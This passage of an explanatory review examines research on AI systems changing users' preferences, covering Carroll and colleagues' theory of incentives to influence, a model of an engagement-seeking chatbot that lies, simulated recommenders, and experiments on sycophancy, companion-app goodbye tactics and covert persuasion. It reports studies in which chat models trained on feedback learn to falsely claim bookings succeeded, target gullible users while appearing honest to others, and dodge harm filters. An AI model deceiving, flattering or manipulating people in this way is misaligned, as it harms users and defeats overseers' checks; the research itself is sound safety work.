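The example depends on its numbers, which a defender of the objective could dispute. If becoming a believer is really that bad for ordinary Bob, his −100 should be a larger penalty that grows with the number of steps he stands to lose. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his scores in the same way, and ordinary Bob could raise his again, without end. Adding the scores of different selves makes sense only if they use the same scale, and nothing in the data guarantees that they do.

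A case in the paper's appendix avoids the dispute about which Bob is right, because the original and influenced selves both prefer to be left alone at every step. The original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 15, but influencing twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving the person into a state in which they rate both options higher, although they oppose the influence before and after. Average ratings can therefore rise even if the user would not have agreed to the change at any point.

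In another example, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energized, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, or would at least hesitate to stop it. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the preferences and how they change can distinguish them. The model omits the features that separate a good teacher from a manipulator, such as openness and response to reasons, so somebody has to add them.

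### When changing people pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is not a freak of its numbers. Their Theorem 1 covers situations with a finite number of states and two possible reward functions, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁). Nothing happens by chance, only a particular action in a particular state s* brings about the change, and the change is permanent. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average score per step, in the very long run, of following policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

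r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive number ε. Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state just after the change, and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never make the change. If the condition holds, then for a long enough horizon every best-scoring policy changes the person. In words, if changed people can be made even slightly more satisfied per step than unchanged ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing them.

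The proof works because a one-time loss is followed by a gain that continues indefinitely. Reaching s* and making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so any loss during those steps eventually stops affecting the long-run average. After that, the system gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss. If changing Maya would lose the system 500 points because of her annoyance and then gain it one point a day, it would make up the loss after about 500 days.

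The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing changes him back, but the direct calculation gives the same answer. The theorem doesn't imply that the change is bad, since a tutor who brings a pupil to enjoy mathematics also meets the condition. It also doesn't show that a real system would discover the strategy, or that real people can be changed in this way.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

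Developers can remove some incentives to change preferences by making systems short-sighted, but a short horizon also hides delayed harms. A system that optimizes only the next step has no incentive to turn Bob into a believer, because that step loses 100 points, and it cannot learn strategies that take longer than its horizon. But a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, even though clickbait leaves readers disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender with a longer horizon can account for that lost trust.

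A longer horizon can make slower kinds of manipulation worthwhile, so there is no general rule about which horizon is safe. In one example that Carroll and colleagues construct, the system cannot influence the person within one step. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but influence is not the best policy. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but not for sixteen or more.

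A developer may also think that a system is short-sighted when it is not. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the results of its recommendations and deploys it again, each round improves the policy a little. With accurate enough predictions, the process ends at the policy that long-range planning would have chosen, even though the system appears to choose one step at a time. The effective horizon is therefore the longest one in the measure being predicted, so a feed that learns to predict whether people return next month is in effect planning a month ahead. Prediction errors, changing audiences and rules that add variety to a feed all weaken this argument, and the paper does not establish by how much.

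### Freezing the first preferences

Another approach is to score everything by the preferences people had at the start, so that a system gains nothing from changing the preferences used to judge it. This works if Bob doesn't yet believe in conspiracy theories when the developer measures his preferences, and the system leaves him alone. If he is already a believer, the best policy under this scoring is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will still want conspiracy theories.

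In another example, Charlie endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot that optimizes those initial preferences will encourage these ways of thinking, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Optimizing initial preferences also doesn't remove all influence. Derek, the would-be poet, ends up rating every further step of the life he had wanted at −10. The method would give a single early act of consent the authority that Mill refused to give a contract to sell oneself into slavery.

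### Eight objectives and whose consent they count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each is also a view about whose agreement matters, as the last column of the table spells out.

| Objective | What it maximizes | How it fails | Whose consent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the preferences of that moment | Rewards turning people into easier or more generous judges, as with Bob | Each self's, but only for its own moment |
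| Final reward | The score of the whole history by the last preferences | Gives the system a free hand to change the judge | The changed person's |
| Initial reward | The score of the whole history by the first preferences | Locks preferences in, or makes Derek a miserable poet | The first self's, for good |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Cannot value improvements that only the system could bring, and still makes Derek a poet | That of a hypothetical self who never used the system |
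| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, while leaving preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits nothing except inaction | The present self's, but nobody can consent to being changed |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score by present preferences | Chooses clickbait, and keeps a believer believing | The present self's, with no thought for later ones |
| Privileged reward | The score of the whole history by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change people for the worse | That of the self the designer trusts |
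| ParetoUD | A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach | Often permits nothing except inaction | Every possible self's, each with a veto |

Under simplifying assumptions, common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Training recommenders by reinforcement learning on clicks is close to using real-time reward. Training on human comparisons of finished answers is like using final reward, because the rater judges after the answer has had its effect. That helps explain flattery, since an answer can get a higher rating by persuading the rater as well as by being good.

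People also apply the final reward standard when they defend Maya's dependence by pointing out that she is glad of it. Of the eight standards, it leaves the most room for influence. Even with a horizon of one step, the best action under this standard is to make Bob a believer, because he will then score that step at +100, while ordinary Bob would have scored inaction at +10.

The last objective in the table is closest to a strict rule of consent. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

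EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π of doing nothing), for every θ in Θ,

where EUθ is the expected total score by the standards of θ. ParetoUD looks among such policies for one that nobody could improve on for one self without making things worse for another. It can permit influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may then encourage either career. All seven other objectives can produce a system whose existence is, by at least one self's standards, worse than nothing.

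The drawback is that Diana stays on the couch, since her tired self objects to every nudge. Selves who would exist only if the system created them also get a veto. Suppose an assistant could offer Bob reliable news, which he would like now but would hate if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the assistant is able to turn him into one, the news fails the test, even if it never does so. Carroll and colleagues suggest that where no action passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for a product that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but it would also rule out many tutors and therapists.

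None of the eight objectives can directly represent a meta-preference like the one in Maya's imagined note, because the model's reward functions score actions and their results but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest allowing reward functions to score these changes too, which would let people say which ones they accept. The designer would still have to decide whose scores to use.

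Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the criticism further in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences are layered, from passing urges through practical goals to identity and values, and that people partly construct them as they act and answer questions. Asking is itself an intervention, since the wording or order of questions changes the answers. If so, no neutral measurement could supply the reward functions that a DR-MDP takes as given. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern the whole path of change so that it remains coherent, well informed, protected against manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions make openness and reasons part of the problem again. But the circularity objection still applies to a test of what Maya accepts on reflection unless designers specify which Maya does the reflecting.

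### A model of deception for engagement

A system can also raise engagement by changing what users believe about themselves. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) analyzes an emotional support chatbot that earns a point whenever the user talks to it. The user is in a bad emotional state with probability p, and otherwise in a good one. She finds talking worthwhile only if she believes the probability that she is in a bad state is at least x. The chatbot detects which state she is in and sends her a message about it.

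Take p = 0.3 and x = 0.6. Left to herself, the user never talks. The strategy that maximizes engagement is to tell her the truth whenever she is in a bad state, and to tell her falsely that she is in one on some of her good days. The share of good days on which it can lie without losing her trust is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x = 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 29%.

She then hears on 50 days in 100 that she needs support, and this is true on 30 of those days. The message is therefore exactly 60% likely to be true, so she talks on those 50 days, and engagement rises from 0 to 50%.

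Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies don't leave her worse off. In their model she gets 1 − x for talking on a bad day, x for staying away on a good day, and nothing otherwise. Her average is 0.42 whether she uses the lying chatbot or never talks. However, they treat an honest chatbot as having no more effect than a silent one, which is a mistake by their own payoffs. An honest chatbot would lead her to talk on exactly the 30 bad days, for an average of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. The lies therefore deprive her of the entire 0.12 she would have gained from an honest chatbot. Comparing users' outcomes only with how they would fare without the app doesn't reveal this loss.

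The result about self-knowledge is more useful. If the user's own sense of how she is doing is correct with probability α, the share of good days on which the chatbot can lie is multiplied by (1 − α)/α. At 80% accuracy, it falls from 29% to about 7%. A user's independent judgment of her own state therefore protects her, though the protection would be weakest for someone who has got used to asking the app how she feels.

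### Simulated recommenders

The calculation about Bob shows that influence would be rewarded, and simulations can test whether a learning system discovers this. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an early test by Evans and Kasirzadeh. They built simulated users who reacted like the people in a 2018 study, who became more polarized after seeing opposing views on social media. A simple learning algorithm then learned to polarize the simulated users. Sparr then trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but stressed that the work did not show that such manipulation was happening, or even that it was possible with the methods of the time.

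In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. Each simulated user had a position on a circle of tastes and usually picked a nearby item from the selection shown. The user's tastes then drifted toward the kinds of items they expected to find more of. The researchers made users in two regions of the circle more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there.

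A real company sees only what it showed people and what they chose, so the researchers limited their user model to the same information. They used 10,000 histories of ten steps each and kept a quarter of them for checking. The model estimates a user's next preferences from past choices, then uses that estimate to predict the next choice. The researchers train it by comparing predicted choices with actual ones. To test a recommender that nobody has used yet, they have it make a selection for a simulated user, use the model to predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat. The predictions came close to those of a method that was given an exact description of how the users' tastes worked.

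The researchers compared changes in users' tastes with "natural preference shifts", meaning the way tastes would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They then scored what users consumed against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. The table gives the average totals over 1,000 simulated histories. The last column comes from the paper and differs slightly from the sum of the rounded figures.

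| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning over a long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| The same, with a penalty for unnatural shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender pushed most users' tastes into one small region. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Judged by users' current tastes alone, the long-horizon recommender scores 31% better than the short-sighted one. A company that measured only engagement would have released it, and its users would have enjoyed what they saw. Its total score, however, is 35% worse. That comparison assumes that users' earlier tastes, and the tastes they would otherwise have had, should also count.

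Adding those two standards to the training objective eliminated the problem in the simulation but reduced engagement. The method has weaknesses. People's tastes don't develop naturally when they are shown random items, and the penalty also discourages changes that a user would be right to welcome. The learned user model also overrated the manipulative recommender, estimating its total at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, though the penalized version still scored higher under that model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

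### Chat models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) studied the question in chat assistants in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each of four settings, other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

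- In conversations like therapy sessions, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.
- Users asking for advice were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the rest of the conversation higher if they had done it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
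- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, even though conversations were only one or two exchanges long. This supports the warning that a short horizon does not solve the problem. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where theory predicts worse manipulation, but training became unstable and the behavior was not noticeably worse.

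Not every user rewards bad advice, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. When only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice. The descriptions of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to tell the groups apart when their descriptions differed in other ways.

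With this kind of targeting, an assistant's popularity is not evidence that it treats everyone honestly, because 98% of users could truthfully report that it had been honest with them while it manipulated the other 2%. Testing could also miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including none of the exploitable ones. The exploitable users would not complain either, because the training selected for their approval.

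The safeguards worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even without these examples, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no worse on those tests than the original. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model went from lying about successful bookings to trying to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a company that checked this reasoning for ill intent could easily be reassured.

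Experiments with simulated users show that an incentive exists and that an ordinary training method can find it, but not how much a system changes real people. The language models that played the users gave a thumbs up to bad advice because their instructions led them to, and the advice could not harm them. What share of real users would react like that, and how clearly their messages would identify them, are empirical questions. The four settings also provide more evidence about exploiting weaknesses than about shaping preferences, since nobody measured whether a simulated user's wants changed permanently. Williams and colleagues defend the design by arguing that even a tiny exploitable minority is enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants that measure a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics separately from the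 effect on people's beliefs and behavior.

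## Randomized experiments on people using AI

Williams and colleagues' experiments used simulated users, but real people might see through bad advice or get bored with flattery. Comparing heavy and light users of chatbots can't show how chatbots affect people, because any link with loneliness may arise partly because lonely people turn to chatbots. A randomized experiment assigns people to different AIs by chance, so a later difference between large groups most likely comes from the AI.

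Randomized experiments can look for four defects in the choice to rely on AI. People may wrongly predict what using it will be like or how it will affect them, they may be influenced without knowing it, and they may keep using it out of compulsion. Feinberg's list includes some form of each of these three. It omits the fourth defect, which is that the AI may change what people want.

### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

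*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of talking every weekday to an AI designed to befriend its users. The researchers modified Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, so they could adjust how strongly its responses encouraged a relationship.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair sought a relationship, for example through jokes, displays of emotion or claims of personal experience, and the other avoided one. Training then searched for the vector that made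 the first kind of answer more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted. During a conversation the model ran with

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

and each participant kept the same value of λ throughout: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but participants could have undone it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, strongly steered models barely changed, while models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The friendly settings were not unusual among released models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the typical 2025 model behaved like their own at a λ of about 0.28.

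The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The main comparisons are between everyone whose chatbot had a positive λ (friendly) and everyone whose chatbot had a negative λ (cold).

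The steering made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On a standard test, its sycophancy rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. So we can't tell how much of the trial's results came from friendliness and how much from flattery.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys.

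In the first session, participants rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from participants tiring of the friendly chatbots, and the rest from their finding the cold ones more engaging. Participants never found the friendly chatbots clearly more helpful. They also preferred a friendliness setting (λ) of 0.5 to a setting of 1, so more friendliness wasn't always more attractive.

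The measures of wanting did not show this decline. Each week, Kirk and colleagues measured "separation distress" by asking participants how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Separation distress was 6 points higher with friendly chatbots and rose over the month in all groups, faster with the friendlier ones. After four weeks, people who had used friendly chatbots also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on that rating a month later.

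Kirk and colleagues then estimated, for each participant, whether liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Across all participants, including those with the coldest chatbots, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as showing signals of dependency formation. This figure is less striking than it looks. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would have shown this pattern if the two had moved independently. In most people, liking and wanting rose or fell together. The largest group, at 45%, liked the AI more and wanted it more, as we would expect if they had found something they valued.

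The better evidence is the difference between groups, which Kirk and colleagues express as a number needed to harm. This is a measure from epidemiology of how many people have to be exposed to something for one more of them to have the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25% with friendly chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The difference was larger between people who had emotional conversations with a friendly chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. There, about one more person in every 11 showed the pattern, a difference of about 9 points, or roughly 27% against 18%.

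The "harm" in the number needed to harm of 23 is a pattern in two sets of ratings, not an illness, and the comparison group was also using AI every weekday, so the figure doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent. The test behind the 23 looked only for an increase (p = 0.025). Testing for a change in either direction would put the result right at the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the 11 is stronger (p = 0.002).

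Separation distress may also be a poor measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is ending without craving it. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also measured behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a single-session study, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between them might explain this. Within the main trial, people with friendly chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

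Friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties). The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects, good or bad. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, but no worse than people who had a single session. This suggests that they missed a benefit more than that they were harmed, though the comparison with the single-session group was again not randomized.

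The trial is most relevant to mistaken forecasts. Someone who chose a friendly chatbot after one session would have overestimated how much more engaging it would be a month later. Companies also typically rely on single conversations when they collect preferences for training. But nobody asked participants to predict anything, so we don't know how many would have been wrong.

The trial is weaker evidence of compulsion, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid participants for them, so it didn't test whether anyone could resist a craving. Friendly chatbots did increase participants' desire for future AI companionship. They also changed beliefs that could affect that desire. Participants with friendly chatbots saw the AI as more of a friend, and their belief that AI is really conscious was 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Whether they learned something or were misled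 about consciousness depends on whether such systems are conscious, but a model steered to claim experiences it never had is a poor source of evidence about that.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Sadness when the week's conversations end doesn't show that a person is unhappy with the habit. Economists who study social media have tested more directly whether people would rather use something less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Those who received it used the targeted apps about 16% less. This suggests that some of them wanted to cut back, because people who are happy with how much they use an app gain nothing by limiting it.

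Other participants were paid to use the apps less for about three weeks. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than people who had never been paid, which suggests that using an app today makes people use it more tomorrow. The economists built both findings into a model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

Usage figures can't make this distinction, because an hour someone wanted to spend looks the same as one they would have prevented if they could. Allcott and Gentzkow, with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, had earlier paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Participants reported slightly better wellbeing, and they used Facebook less even after they were free to return. This break resembles the month without the assistant that would help Maya test her preference.

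An equivalent AI experiment would offer a random half of an assistant's users a limit they could set in advance, perhaps on late-night chats or on asking for personal advice, and measure how many accepted it and how far their use fell. None of the AI experiments described here did that. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a related question, whether people can tell when AI will be useful to them. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, on matters such as investing or sharing money. Before each one, they said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about it or save the conversation for a later decision. These choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants.

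People tended to ask for the chatbot when they later found it more useful and more enjoyable. This supports the argument from consent, at least when people are predicting effects only minutes ahead. It can't show that Maya could have foreseen the effects of two years.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", according to a 2025 preprint of the study. The other half used a version instructed to treat the user's actions as the opposite.

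People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a dispute that users of an online forum had judged to be their fault. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

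This is evidence of hidden influence. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment, the more objective they thought the adviser was, the more its flattery affected them. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them, but they still didn't know that the AI would have taken their side whatever they had done, and they needed to know that to discount its opinion. If Maya asked such an assistant about the quarrel with her sister, she could understand every sentence of its answer without knowing that it would have sided with her regardless.

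The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the flattery. Both chatbots gave predetermined verdicts, and Cheng and colleagues included no neutral one because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some of the difference by making people too apologetic. No one could check who had been in the wrong in 800 private quarrels.

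In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. If someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" when the real rule is "any numbers that go up", an assistant might offer 8, 10, 12 as an example. The example follows the real rule, but because it was picked to fit the guess, it can't reveal that the guess is too narrow. Even a perfectly logical user can become too confident by mistaking such examples for a random sample of the evidence, growing more certain with each one. Participants who used an ordinary GPT model became about 5 points more confident between the first round and the third. The change was small and varied a lot from person to person, but it illustrates a common problem, which is that users don't know how an assistant chose what to tell them.

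In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants said which way they were leaning before each decision and were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or none. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations further from their initial leanings than people who had no chatbot. They also did slightly better on questions that had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the chatbot would push people further the way they already leaned.

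These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a hostile one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, extra sycophancy cancelled much of the benefit, but people still did not become more extreme than those without a chatbot. A flattering assistant may therefore be better than no advice and worse than honest advice. Comparing it only with no advice would hide what people lose by not getting honest advice, as in Pahuja and colleagues' model. People probably also resist flattery less in a quarrel than in an exercise about investing, but neither experiment tested both.

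### Which assistants people prefer

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the critical one. These ratings measure intention rather than actual return, and the difference may partly reflect reluctance to go back to a chatbot that always took the other side.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 500 people a fairer choice by having them briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose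 another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

This looks like an informed choice, because they had tried the alternatives. But each trial lasted only three exchanges, and nobody told them how longer use might affect them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one type of chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks or used no chatbot. The researchers picked dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or dropping a friend, so that a chatbot's agreement could do harm.

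By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This difference was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for participants with the neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers' analysis suggests this was because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The smaller that difference was, the less satisfying they found human company.

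This experiment is the closest of these to Maya's history. The sycophantic chatbot changed what people wanted from conversations, or at least what they compared them with, so the circularity problem applies to their approval of the chatbot. The effects are small, though, and the result on social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure. Some participants may also have been right that their friends don't listen very well. A three-week experiment can't show whether the change would grow, level off or disappear once the sessions stopped.

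People don't seem to want unlimited flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of a GPT model, to discuss policy or get comments on their emails. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged the models' answers, and this version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. But participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one, and their emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that people enjoyed their chatbot less when it was made more sycophantic, and they suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

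If so, a company that trains on approval has some reason to leave flattery in, though little reason to add it. The people in these experiments weren't asking to be deceived, and they couldn't see that the assistant they rated higher was less reliable. Although their ratings are good evidence of how the conversation felt, they do little to show that people consented to the errors.

### Replies to a goodbye

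In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how often companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, and whether it works. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app can evidently operate without such tactics.

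In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further time spent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
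| A pretence of physically holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic kept people talking longer, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The hint at one more thing made people curious, while the other tactics mostly made them angry enough to reply. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite while doing so. Minutes of use are therefore a flawed measure of what people want, since they include time people spent trying to leave.

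The results fit Daniel's case only in part. His app's plea most resembles the last reply in the table, which kept people 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye, far less than Daniel's forty minutes. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because people feel they owe little to a chatbot they met fifteen minutes earlier. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to go to bed. The experiment shows that a company can influence when people leave, but it doesn't show compulsion, because people were able to leave and did so soon afterwards.

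Whether the influence was hidden depends on the tactic. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, and needy or coercive messages had the largest effect. Customers are therefore more likely to give up the app over these messages than over a well-timed hint, which kept them using it longest.

### Advice with a hidden goal

In the experiments described so far, the chatbot had no aim beyond gaining the user's approval or prolonging the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a secret aim. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, first stated a view on a public policy, on how to split an investment between two funds, or on which of two food supplements to take. A third of them then read cards that favored one side. The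 rest discussed the question with the model, which was instructed to persuade them of one side without telling them it was doing so. It was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these participants and not to deceive the other half.

On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did. Participants were also more willing to sign a petition after the policy discussions, and more of them put part of a cash bonus into their chosen strategy after the investment discussions. On supplements the results were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already leaned toward. Results also differed between countries, with India differing most, so a company can't assume that results from a test on Americans will hold elsewhere.

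In the policy discussions, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies and the other version in 9%, but the two were about equally persuasive. A safety test that only counted appeals to fear and guilt would therefore have missed most of the model's influence. Both versions concealed their aim. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this could count as hidden influence even if every argument was sound, provided that the concealed aim exploited a weakness such as misplaced trust.

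The studies don't show how many participants were manipulated in a stricter sense. Some may have changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons, and the researchers measured only the change. The funds and supplements were also invented. Participants gave their final views straight after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted.

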